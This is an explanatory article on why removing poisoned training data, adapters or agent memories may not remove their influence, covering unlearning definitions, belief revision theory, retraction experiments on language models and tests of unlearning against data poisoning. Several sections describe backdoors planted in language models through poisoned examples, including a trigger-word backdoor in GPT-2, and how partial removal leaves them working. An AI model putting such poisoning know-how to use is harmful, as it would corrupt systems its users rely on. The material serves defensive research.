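# Why removing a compromised component may not remove its influence on a model

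## What does it mean to remove a component's influence?

An AI system built around a language model usually has parts that its operators can handle separately: the model's training data, add-on weights for a special task, other model instances that do pieces of the work, and a store of memories from earlier sessions. Any of these can turn out to be wrong, broken or planted by an attacker. Removing the component is the obvious repair and is often easy, but undoing its effects on the rest of the system is a separate task.

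Machine unlearning developed as a research field around one version of this problem, the removal of training data from a finished model, largely in response to privacy laws that let people demand the erasure of their data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) quotes the aim of Cao and Yang, who coined the term in 2015: systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly". Forgetting the lineages is the hard part. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) notes that deleting someone's record from a database may keep it out of future models but doesn't change existing ones. A footnote adds that the record may still influence future models if developers build them from the old ones.

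### Where a component leaves its mark

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm takes the data in small batches. For each batch, it works out how a slight change to each weight would reduce the model's error, and makes those changes. Each example therefore changes a great many weights, starting from the values earlier examples left, and no weight belongs to any particular example. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) starts from the point that nobody can find one training example in a model's weights and delete it like a row in a database.

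Poisoned data are training examples that someone has altered or planted so that a model trained on them misbehaves. If the misbehaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, it is called a backdoor. For example, a coding model with a backdoor might write sound code except when a user's files contain a certain odd comment. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) stress in *Position* that the attacker wants the model to learn a general behaviour from the poisoned examples, not to memorise them. A model that can no longer recite the examples may therefore still have the behaviour.

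An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes what a model does. Developers use adapters because adjusting every weight for every new task takes a lot of computing resources. In the common "low-rank" design, the original table of weights, W, stays frozen. The adapter adds a second table, BA, which is the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 adapter needs only 65,536. The operator can detach the adapter, so that the model computes with W again, or merge it by storing W + BA as the new table.

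Agents are language models that software runs in a loop, with tools to call and results to act on. Their weights usually stay fixed while they work, but their input changes. The model receives only what the software puts into that input, so any information it needs later has to be stored and retrieved. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this as a loop of writing, managing and reading. In systems with several agents, a subagent does part of a task and reports back, and the others read its report in the transcript or in a running summary. In one set-up in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), the software makes each new summary from the previous summary plus the latest message. A message can therefore keep influencing summaries long after it is no longer in the model's input.

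A component's influence can also persist outside summaries. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists pending plans, records of tool use and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate computations so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) shows how a single fact about a user, such as a medical restriction that a scheduling assistant has to respect, can reach prompts, memories, learned skills and, in some systems, weights.

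### The never-exposed reference

The usual standard for removal compares the repaired system with a never-exposed reference, meaning the same system had it never been exposed to the component. The component's influence is the difference between the current system and that reference, and removal succeeds to the extent that the repaired system matches the reference. Completing a checklist of deletions doesn't show that they match, because the component can leave traces in many places.

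Researchers have arrived at this standard from several directions. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) takes it from cryptography. The paper compares a real world, in which a person gives data to a company and later asks for its deletion, with an ideal world in which the person never contacted the company. The company's memory and its exchanges with third parties must look the same, or very nearly the same, in both worlds. Yao and colleagues compare a running agent with a "twin" that received every other input but never observed the unwanted item.

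A small example shows the kind of leftover influence the standard detects. A purchasing office drops any supplier whose average risk score is above 15. One supplier has scores of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60, which average 20, so the office's software records a decision to drop it. Somebody later discovers that the 60 was false and deletes it. The remaining scores average 10, but the decision stands until someone recomputes it, because deleting a score does not make the software apply the rule again.

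The score file of the office that never received the 60 holds the same four 10s as the cleaned file, and searching either file for a 60 would find nothing. But the records of the office that received the 60 still contain a decision to drop the supplier, which the other office never made, and that decision is the false score's remaining influence.

Recomputing the decision may still not be enough. If the office has already written to the supplier and moved its orders elsewhere, correcting the record does not undo those actions. The formal work mostly excludes such cases. Yao and colleagues prove that an agent can return to exactly the state of its twin, but they assume that nothing it did after seeing the item has had lasting effects outside, so that its surroundings can be restored to a saved state. Garg and colleagues, in their basic definition, forbid the company to reveal the data to any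 outsider. These assumptions are reasonable for a theorem, but an agent that sends emails and places orders will often break them.

A subtler difficulty is that the data left after a deletion can reveal what was deleted. Chourasia and Shah (2022) illustrate this in *Forget Unlearning* with a "model" that is just a sum. Suppose the database is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}, and an observer wants to know whether the middle record was −1 or 1. The curator publishes the sum, which is −1 in the first case and 1 in the second. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion; otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The middle record is deleted in both cases. The curator then recomputes the sum from only the remaining records, and gets 2 if the middle record was −1 and −2 if it was 1. An observer who knows how people react to the published sum can therefore infer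 the middle record from the new sum.

So a model retrained on the remaining data is the never-exposed reference only if the component did not influence those data. In the purchasing office, the false 60 might have led staff to stop collecting scores for the supplier. The file would then lack scores that the never-exposed office has, and no calculation on the four remaining scores could recover them.

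### The formal definition for training data

For training data, researchers have defined the standard mathematically. The forget set contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set contains all the others. The obvious way to build the reference model is to train a new one from scratch on the retain set. This takes too much compute for large models, so researchers look for a procedure that needs less compute and gives an equivalent result.

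"Equivalent" needs care, because training is random. Starting weights and the order of the examples vary from run to run, and two runs on identical data give two different models. *Making AI Forget You* (2019) therefore compares distributions: a deletion procedure is correct if it produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Its basic definition covers only deletions that people choose independently of the model, which is the condition that fails in Chourasia and Shah's example. Neel and colleagues set out an approximate version that allows some slack, and Triantafillou and colleagues write it as a pair of inequalities:

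Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

Here D is the full training set, S the forget set and D∖S the retain set. A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the original model and A(D∖S) the retrained one. U is the unlearning procedure, which takes the original model, the forget set and the data and returns a repaired model. The inequalities must hold for every collection R of possible models. ε (epsilon) sets a multiplicative margin between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) sets a small additive one, which allows rare outcomes that retraining would never produce.

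Let R be the set of models that get a certain question wrong, and suppose retraining produces a model in R 20 percent of the time. With ε = 0.1, the multiplier e^ε is about 1.105. If δ = 0.01, the repaired model must be in R between roughly 17 and 23 percent of the time. The definition needs both inequalities because the first gives the lower limit and the second gives the upper limit. At ε = 3, the multiplier is about 20, so the upper limit exceeds 100 percent and the guarantee no longer limits how often the repaired model gets the question wrong.

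Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning, where the repaired model has the same distribution as a retrained one. For neural networks, the only known way to achieve this is to retrain all or part of the model, according to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a research competition. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model to resemble a retrained one, which takes less computation.

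The remaining choice is whether only the published model has to match, or everything the operator keeps, including saved intermediate results. Neel and colleagues distinguish these two guarantees, the second of which is stricter. Chourasia and Shah show that a procedure can pass the test on each published model and still reveal the deleted data over a series of releases, because its saved computations retained that data.

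The retrained model may still answer questions about the forget set correctly, because it generalises from other data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image model retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman, which might still produce a recognisable Spiderman. That outcome is consistent with the definition above, but it won't satisfy someone who wanted no more Spiderman, because their goal was to control the model's outputs rather than to remove the influence of particular pictures. Retraining the largest models just for comparison is also impractical. Yoon and colleagues accept this and recommend a stated stand-in, such as the last version saved before the forget set entered training.

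### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different problems. They use "untraining" to mean undoing the effect of training on specific examples. An untrained model is compared with one retrained without the forget set S, so the inequalities above define untraining. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour or concept that the examples represent. The comparison is then with a model retrained without S-full, the set of all training examples that display the behaviour, including those nobody has identified.

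A dataset of shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The forget set contains two circles and a star. Retraining the model without those three examples untrains them perfectly. The retrained model still classifies the two circles correctly because the dataset has plenty of other circles to learn from, but it now gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. Unlearning "being a circle or a star" would require a model that had never seen any circle or star.

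Suppose an attacker planted a backdoor using 100 poisoned examples and investigators found 60 of them. Perfectly untraining those 60 would produce a model indistinguishable from one trained on the clean data plus the other 40. If 40 examples are enough to install the backdoor, it would still work in the repaired model, even though ε and δ, which measure the difference from a model retrained without the 60, would both be zero. How well unlearning methods work against real poison has to be tested by experiment. Untraining the forget set and removing the backdoor amount to the same goal when the set contains every poisoned example, but a defender can seldom be sure that it does.

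How much untraining changes a model depends on how much the model relied on the particular examples in the forget set. One measure of this is the memorisation score, which is the probability that a model gets an example right when the example was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because no model would give that answer without having seen the example. An ordinary photograph of a cat labelled "cat" scores near zero. If every example in the forget set scores near zero, and removing them would hardly affect predictions on other examples either, the right way to untrain them is to leave the model as it is. Unlearning the behaviour those examples represent could still require a large change to the model.

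Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of unlearning is only a sketch. A handful of examples does not determine which behaviour they illustrate, and some abilities, such as detecting edges in images, draw on so much of the data that no natural S-full exists. Researchers also disagree about the vocabulary. Yoon and colleagues would keep "machine unlearning" for the retraining definition and call the removal of behaviours something else, such as suppression or editing, which is nearly the reverse of Triantafillou and colleagues' usage. The common phrases "exact unlearning" and "approximate unlearning" keep the older sense, in which the target is a specific set of examples.

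### Copies, changes and conclusions

Removing a component can leave behind different kinds of remnants, which call for different repairs. The simplest is a copy. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent a private code. The agent stores the message and later writes a summary that repeats the code. When the user deletes the message, the code remains in the summary. This summary is a derived record, which is anything the system produced from an earlier record and stored. If the system keeps provenance, a note of which sources each stored item came from, an operator can trace the summary and delete or rebuild it. Even without provenance, a search for the code would find this summary.

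A component can also cause changes elsewhere, such as shifts in weights during training or people withdrawing their own data because of what a model revealed. These changes contain no text to search for, so the operator has to compare the system's behaviour with that of a reference system that was never exposed to the component, or with the best available substitute.

A component can also leave behind conclusions drawn from it, which may not repeat its content. The decision to drop the supplier, for example, does not contain the number 60. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary that reduces a hostile exchange to a remark that the discussion has become heated, which omits the insults but keeps the judgment about the conversation. In practice the categories overlap, and a single summary can hold both a copied fact and a conclusion drawn from it. But unlike a copy or a shifted weight,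 a conclusion has reasons, and the withdrawn component may have been only one of them. If the supplier had also missed three deliveries, the office might have dropped it without ever seeing the false score.

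## Should a conclusion fall when its evidence is withdrawn?

Suppose the purchasing office also has a rule to drop any supplier that misses three deliveries. If the supplier with the false score of 60 missed none, the score was the only basis for dropping it, and the decision should be reversed when the score is withdrawn. If the supplier did miss three, the decision should stand, because the delivery rule alone requires it.

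The office can therefore get a repair wrong by keeping a conclusion that has lost its only support, or by throwing out one that the remaining evidence still supports. Either mistake leaves the office different from the never-exposed reference. Undoing everything that the false score contributed to might bring back a supplier that doesn't deliver.

Belief revision is the study of how a reasoner should change its beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the field took shape in the 1980s from computer scientists' work on updating databases and philosophers' work on rational belief change.

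### Truth maintenance

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle published a "truth maintenance system", a program that works alongside a reasoning program and records the reasons for that program's beliefs. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) gives a simplified formal description of it. The system stores statements and reasons. Each statement is either "in", meaning that the reasoning program currently believes it, or "out". A reason, written (I, O, c), makes statement c "in" if every statement on list I is "in" and every statement on list O is "out". A premise has a reason with two empty lists, so it depends on no other statement.

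With the four genuine scores left aside, the purchasing office's reasons would look like this:

1. The supplier has a score of 60 (premise).
2. The average is above 15, because the supplier has a score of 60.
3. The supplier missed three deliveries (premise).
4. Drop the supplier, because the average is above 15.
5. Drop the supplier, because it missed three deliveries.

Withdrawing the false score means deleting reason 1. The system then works out which statements still have support. The score goes out, and so does the statement about the average, which had no other reason. Reason 4 no longer applies, but reason 5 still does, so the decision to drop the supplier stays in. If the supplier had missed no deliveries, reasons 3 and 5 would not exist and the decision would go out too.

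Two beliefs should not be kept only because they support each other. For example, a manager might write that the supplier is unreliable because the office dropped it, and later list "unreliable" as a reason for dropping it. A program that only checked whether each belief had some reason would keep both forever. Doyle's system requires a chain of reasons that never loops back on itself, so if the score was the only outside support, neither statement is still accepted once the score is withdrawn.

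The O list is for defaults. An office might trust a supplier's invoices unless it has a report of fraud. It stops trusting them if a report arrives, and trusts them again if someone withdraws the report as false. A correct repair can therefore restore beliefs that the bad component had suppressed, as well as remove beliefs that it had supported.

When no reason uses the O list, the surviving beliefs depend only on the surviving reasons. The system then holds the same beliefs it would have held without the withdrawn premise, provided that it would still have recorded the same reasons. Defaults can break this guarantee because one set of reasons may allow several sets of beliefs. Doyle's system then tries to pick the set closest to its existing beliefs.

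Suppose an office follows two rules. It buys paper from firm A unless A is insolvent or the office is already buying from firm B, and it buys from B unless it is buying from A. The office starts with A, then switches to B after a false report that A is insolvent. When someone withdraws the report, the rules permit either firm, and the office stays with B because that changes the least. An office that never saw the report would still be buying from A, so the false report still determines where this office buys its paper, even though its reasons for buying from B no longer include the insolvency.

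The system can also use only the reasons that someone has recorded. The office may have decided so quickly because of the false score that nobody checked the delivery records. Reason 5 would then be missing, and the system would reinstate the supplier, even though the office might well have checked the deliveries and dropped the supplier if it had never seen the false score. To avoid this, the office has to trace what the score supported and also review the remaining evidence after withdrawing the score. Provenance records in an agent's memory have the same limitation.

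### Giving up a belief without denying it

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) addressed this problem in *On the logic of theory change*. Their theory, known as AGM, represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences together with everything that follows from them. It describes three operations: expansion adds a sentence, revision adds a sentence and removes whatever contradicts it, and contraction removes a sentence without adding another.

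A retraction that only withdraws support for a belief calls for contraction, which means dropping the belief without adopting its opposite. Someone who learns that a report of rain was invented should stop believing that it rained because of that report, but has no reason to believe that it stayed dry.

Deleting only the unwanted sentence is usually not enough, because other beliefs may imply it. Suppose the office believes that staff copied the scores correctly and that the formula is right. Together, these beliefs imply that the average is right. To give up that conclusion, the office must give up at least one of the two beliefs, and logic alone doesn't determine which. In the AGM procedure, the reasoner takes the largest subsets of its beliefs that don't imply the unwanted sentence, picks the best of them, and keeps only the beliefs they share. If we ignore further logical consequences,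 there are two such subsets here, one with the belief about copying and one with the belief about the formula. If the office trusts the formula more, it picks the subset with that belief. If it has no preference, it picks both subsets and loses both beliefs, because the subsets have no belief in common.

The procedure aims to lose as little as possible. As a result, it follows a principle called recovery, under which a reasoner who removes a belief and later adds it back regains all their original beliefs. This seems right for someone who loses and then regains the belief that there is a dollar in their pocket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where it seems wrong. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had a child. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have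 a child. Under recovery, the reader must again believe in both the son and the daughter, although the novel was the only source for either.

This happens because an AGM belief set contains every logical consequence of its sentences. "Cleopatra had a son" implies "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". That conditional doesn't imply that she had a child, so it survives the contraction. If the belief that she had a child is later restored, the conditional restores the belief that she had a son. In an AI system, the conditional would be a derived record whose only source had been withdrawn.

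Logicians can avoid this result by using a belief base, which contains only the beliefs the reasoner holds independently. The reasoner derives all other beliefs from the base and loses them when their support is removed. If the reader's base contains only the beliefs that Cleopatra had a son and that she had a daughter, giving up the belief that she had a child removes both, and no conditional remains that could bring them back.

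Two people can have the same beliefs but different bases for them. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. If they had learned only that their information about the party was unreliable, Bob should have had no opinion about Smith's vote.

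A list of Abe's and Bob's conclusions would not show how either should react to the news. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue more generally that an account of belief revision has to use the arguments behind the beliefs, not just the beliefs and the logical relations between them. An operator who has a complete list of an agent's stored conclusions, but no record of how the agent reached them, faces the same difficulty.

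### Does a reasoner need to remember its reasons?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that people generally don't need such records. In *Change in View* (1986) he contrasted two theories. On a foundations theory, a person must keep track of the justifications for their beliefs and give up any belief that no longer has an adequate one. On a coherence theory, a person may keep a belief until they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good.

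Feldman (1989), in a review of the book, sets out Harman's argument for the coherence theory. People mostly can't remember their original justifications, and they shouldn't try, because doing so would clutter their minds with information they don't need. A theory that required them to remember would therefore require them to abandon most of their beliefs. Harman also appealed to psychological experiments in which people kept beliefs after the original evidence for them had been destroyed.

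Even under the coherence theory, some conclusions must be given up when their evidence is retracted. If a manager remembers that the false score was the only reason for dropping the supplier, both theories require the manager to give up the decision. They differ over a manager who has forgotten the reason, hears that the score of 60 was false, doesn't connect it with the decision, and goes on avoiding the supplier. Harman's theory allows that. But the false score still influences the office, so the repair has failed by the never-exposed standard, even if the manager is reasonable.

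Feldman replies that a belief can acquire a new justification after losing its first one, an obvious alternative that he says Harman left out. For example, Feldman no longer knew why he had first believed that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him on this one. He thinks a belief that next Sunday would be sunny, held with no forecast and no such general grounds, would be unjustified even though nothing had counted against it. Feldman's middle position suits ordinary memory well. It helps less after an attack on a system's memory, because the usual reliability of memories about a subject is a poor reason to trust one that somebody may have planted.

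Peter Gärdenfors, one of the three originators of AGM, argued in 1990 that keeping track of the sources of beliefs takes extreme effort and is seldom useful, because people rarely have to withdraw a justification. Doyle answers that Gärdenfors gave no analysis of the effort required. Without defaults, the time needed to update the beliefs after a change grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved, and usually much more slowly. With defaults, it can grow exponentially. Gärdenfors's assumption that withdrawals are rare also fits everyday life better than it fits a system in which someone has just found a poisoned source.

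Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", meaning how reluctant a reasoner should be to give each one up, and hoped that this ranking could replace stored reasons. On one definition he discussed, A is a reason for B if giving up A means giving up B as well. Doyle points out that this fails when B has two independent reasons, as with the supplier that has a false score and three missed deliveries. Giving up either reason leaves the other to support B, so neither counts as a reason under this definition.

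Doyle grants that his system is a poor model of how people behave, but he sees no reason why a useful program should reason as people do. He adds that a designer can build in Harman's conservatism by giving each belief a default reason to stay unless something has directly challenged it. With these defaults, a repair that withdrew the 60 would directly challenge the score but not the decision to drop the supplier, so the decision would survive even if the supplier had never missed a delivery.

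### What language models do when support is withdrawn

A language model in a conversation has no separate list of reasons for its conclusions. If a user withdraws a statement, the withdrawal only adds text to the input, which still contains the original statement and the model's earlier answer. The model has to identify what no longer counts and then answer from the rest.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this with ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, ranging from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, received a message withdrawing part of the evidence, and answered the question again. In half the cases, the original answer was still correct after the withdrawal.

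The rule in the simplest task, Priority, is to choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if nobody has priority. In one example, candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the correct answer is B. If the user then withdraws the statement that B has priority, the answer should still be B, because B has the highest score. In the matching case, B swaps scores with another candidate, so withdrawing the statement changes the correct answer to that candidate.

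The models answered the first question correctly almost every time. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1 percent of the cases where the answer should have changed, but in 46.7 percent of those where it should have stayed the same. When Park and colleagues asked the models to write a brief reason before the second answer, accuracy in the cases where the answer should have stayed the same rose to 74.5 percent.

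The other three tasks came from existing tests. The questions in bAbI ask where a person is, given a list of their movements. Those in FOLIO and ProofWriter ask whether a statement follows from a set of premises or rules. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Task | First answer | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with written reason | Should change, with written reason |
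|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

The high score for changed answers on Priority doesn't show that the models reconsidered the evidence. A model that ruled out B and chose the better of the other two candidates would get every case right where the answer should change, and every case wrong where it should stay the same. Some models came close to this, including OLMo-3-7B, which kept the correct answer in 0.2 percent of the cases where it should have, compared with about 33 percent for random guessing among three candidates. Two Gemma models made the same mistake in their written reasons for a case that many models failed. They treated the candidate who had lost priority as ruled out, and named a candidate with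 774 points as the highest scorer even though the one they excluded had 837.

Results varied widely around the average of 46.7 percent. Five of the ten models kept the right answer in fewer than 30 percent of the Priority cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 91.1 percent and Qwen3-32B in 97.8 percent. Success on this task didn't carry over to logic problems. On FOLIO, Qwen3-32B answered 82.2 percent of the first questions correctly but kept the right answer after a withdrawal in only 40.8 percent of cases.

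A similar shortcut works on the two logic tasks. Whenever the answer should change, the new answer is "Unknown", so a model that outputs "Unknown" after every withdrawal scores 100 percent on those cases and zero on the rest. Gemma-3-12B came close to this pattern on FOLIO, scoring 97.0 percent when the answer should have changed and 12.2 percent when it should have stayed the same. Park and colleagues illustrate FOLIO with the premises that every cat is an animal, Milo is a cat and Anna is a teacher. Withdrawing the premise about Anna should not affect the conclusion that Milo is an animal.

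ProofWriter comes closest to Doyle's system. In one example, Anne is quiet because she is blue and blue people are quiet, and also because she is kind and kind people are quiet. The conclusion should stand if the user withdraws only the first line of support, but the answer should become "Unknown" if the user withdraws both. In one such case, one of the models, Qwen3-32B, wrote that "the statement cannot be derived" and then answered "False". This confuses contraction with denial, which the AGM distinction is meant to prevent. However, only 52.7 percent of the models' first answers on ProofWriter were correct, so the withdrawal explains only part of their later failure.

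The pattern was reversed on bAbI. The reports might place Mary first in the kitchen and then in the garden. If the user withdraws the report about the garden, the answer should change to the kitchen. The models made such changes correctly 56.4 percent of the time and kept answers that were still right 64.5 percent of the time. Four models account for this gap, and the other six did slightly or clearly better when the answer should have changed. The gap disappeared with a written reason. The published averages don't show how many of the wrong answers repeated the withdrawn location and how many named another place or "Unknown", so they don't establish that the models were still relying on the withdrawn report.

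A test that includes only removals that should change the answer, or only removals that shouldn't, would miss half of the problem. According to Park and colleagues' comparison with earlier work, ReviseQA (Helwe and colleagues, 2025) removes premises only where the answer should change. In DeltaLogic (Dhanda, 2026), the right answer after support is removed is always "Unknown". DeltaLogic does include cases where the answer should stay the same, but it makes them by adding irrelevant facts. On either test, a model that dropped its conclusion after every removal would do well on the removal cases.

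In a related test, Yang and Jia (2026) study whether a model will admit that its earlier answer was wrong when it receives no new evidence. STALE, by Chao and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents recognise that later observations have made a memory invalid, and whether they act on that. In STALE, new information invalidates the memory, whereas in Park and colleagues' design the user only withdraws evidence.

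### Can instructions or training fix it?

In five of the models, Park and colleagues tested whether inserting an instruction between the withdrawal and the repeated question would help. One version told the model to exclude the withdrawn evidence and keep its previous answer if the remaining evidence still supported it. Instructions of this type raised accuracy on answers that should have stayed the same by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful and accurate. The effect ranged from a gain of 8.6 points on Priority to a loss of 0.8 on FOLIO. These small differences are uncertain because the models' first answers came from separate runs with and without the instructions.

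Training had a much larger effect. The researchers trained an adapter for each of the five models on each task, using 500 examples, or 1,000 for Priority. On new cases from the same task, accuracy on answers that should have stayed the same rose by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. Qwen3-14B went from 17.1 to 99.8 percent on Priority. Accuracy on answers that should have changed also rose on average, so the adapters had not simply taught the models to repeat their earlier answers.

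Most of the improvement did not transfer to other tasks. Models with the Priority adapter kept correct answers more often on the other three tasks, but only by 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter. Llama-3.1-8B got worse on FOLIO, falling from 16.4 to 5.6 percent. Park and colleagues leave open whether the training taught a general ability to reassess evidence or regularities of each task, but the weak transfer suggests that much of what the models learned was specific to the task. An operator who trained a model on one kind of retraction could not assume that it would handle another kind.

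The design also limits how widely the results apply. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The written reasons were short, and longer reasoning might close more of the gap. The 500 FOLIO test cases are variations on only 24 original problems, with changes such as new names and reordered premises. Every withdrawal identified the exact statement to disregard, and all the evidence was still visible in the conversation. An agent working from a summary may have neither advantage. If the summary contains only the decision to drop the supplier, the agent can't check whether the missed deliveries would have justified it.

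## Does unlearning poisoned data undo the poisoning?

Poisoned training data affect a model through the weights they helped set, so the model cannot disregard them as it might a withdrawn statement that is still in the conversation. Developers who discover the poison after training can rebuild the model without it or adjust the existing weights. In experiments so far, adjusting the weights has usually reduced the damage without removing all of it. Rebuilding works if the developers have found all the poison, but it can fail completely if they have missed even a small part.

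### How the main methods work

The most direct way to unlearn poisoned data is to retrain the model from scratch on the remaining data. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the cost of a single training run for a large model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training; Bourtoule and colleagues, 2021) reduces the retraining needed by preparing for deletions in advance. Developers split the data into, say, 20 shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the 20 models' answers by vote. Within a shard, they add the data in slices and save the model after each slice. To delete an example, they go back to the version of that shard's model saved just before the example's slice was added and retrain from there without the example. The other 19 models were not trained on the example, so they don't need retraining. *MUBox*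 (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compares 23 methods and classes only SISA and full retraining as exact.

SISA saves little retraining when many examples have to be deleted. If an attacker's 750 examples are scattered at random over 20 shards, each shard will contain about 37 of them, and all 20 models will need retraining. Developers also have to choose this design before training, and each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which can make it less accurate.

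Approximate methods start from the poisoned model. The simplest is to continue training on the retain set and hope that new updates overwrite the effects of old ones. Some versions add random noise to each update. Others train only the last few layers, either continuing from their current weights or resetting them first.

Ordinary training changes a model's weights to reduce its error on an example, and gradient ascent changes them to increase its error on the forget set. But a model retrained without an example may still handle it well. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for forget sets chosen at random. With 1,000 examples in the forget set, the chance that a retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its accuracy on new data by five percentage points or more is under 1.4 percent. Forcing the error up on such a set therefore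 moves the model away from the retrained one.

In their tests on a small image classifier, most gradient ascent runs either barely changed the model or broke it. They also show that in logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combining ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set can leave the model further from the retrained model than it was before unlearning. Ascent makes more sense for poisoned examples with false labels, since a clean model shouldn't predict those labels, but some poisoned examples are labeled correctly.

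Two of the methods tested below combine these ideas. NegGrad+ does gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set at the same time. SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on the forget set and match them on everything else.

Selective Synaptic Dampening, or SSD, does no further training. It estimates how important each weight is to the forget set and to the training data as a whole, based on how sensitive the model's error is to that weight. If the first importance is more than α times the second, SSD multiplies the weight by

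β = min(λ × importance to all the data ÷ importance to the forget set, 1).

The developer chooses two settings, α and λ. SSD shrinks a weight only if its importance for the forget set is more than α times its importance for all the data, and λ sets how strongly to shrink it. Suppose a weight's importance is 80 for the forget set and 2 for all the data, with α = 10 and λ = 1. Since 80 is more than 10 × 2, SSD shrinks the weight to 2/80, or 2.5 percent, of its former value.

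### When developers know all the poison

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested eight approximate methods under favourable conditions. Each method received the complete list of poisoned examples and was allowed up to 10 percent of the computing power used for the original training. The eight were plain and noisy training on clean data, the two last-layer versions, gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SSD.

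The researchers trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They also trained a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, to judge whether film reviews from the IMDb website were positive or negative. In the main tests, they poisoned about 1.5 percent of the training data, which is 750 of the photographs.

They tried four kinds of poison:

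- Indiscriminate poison lowers the image classifier's accuracy on everything.
- Targeted poison makes the classifier mislabel one particular image. The attacker does this by slightly altering other images, whose labels stay correct.
- A backdoor in GPT-2 makes the model answer "Disney" instead of giving a verdict when a review contains that word.
- Gaussian poison is random noise added to training examples. It does no noticeable harm and serves as a tracer.

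None of the eight methods removed the effects of every kind of poison. The clearest partial success was continued training on clean data, used against indiscriminate poison. Poisoning 1.5 percent of the data had reduced the classifier's accuracy to 81.67 percent. Continued training raised it to 87.71 percent, recovering about four fifths of the loss relative to retraining, which reached 89.24 percent. SCRUB raised it to 85.48 percent. The last-layer methods lowered it, to 71.20 percent when training continued from the existing weights and 49.90 percent when it started from reset ones, and gradient ascent reduced it to chance. With 2.5 percent of the data poisoned, continued training raised accuracy from 69.62 to 86.69 percent.

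Clean training typically failed against targeted poison, but the model's general accuracy stayed high, so an operator who cared only about general accuracy might accept the result. Gradient ascent weakened the targeted poison in the image classifier but lowered accuracy by well over ten points, and it brought no similar improvement in GPT-2. The targeted attack worked on only about 30 percent of the images the researchers aimed it at, so the evidence on that kind of poison comes from those cases. Li and colleagues, who tested a larger set of methods, also found that how well a method removed poison depended heavily on the type of attack.

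### Finding traces that ordinary tests miss

The Gaussian poison let Pawelczyk and colleagues look for influence that has no visible effect on behaviour. They kept a copy of the noise, ξ, that they had added to each image. After training, they took the original clean image and calculated g, the direction in which changing the image's pixels would increase the model's error fastest. They then measured how far g lined up with the noise:

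I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ ÷ (ε‖g‖)

Here ⟨g, ξ⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of g and ξ, ‖g‖ is the length of g, and ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has never been exposed to the noise, g and ξ are unrelated, and I follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

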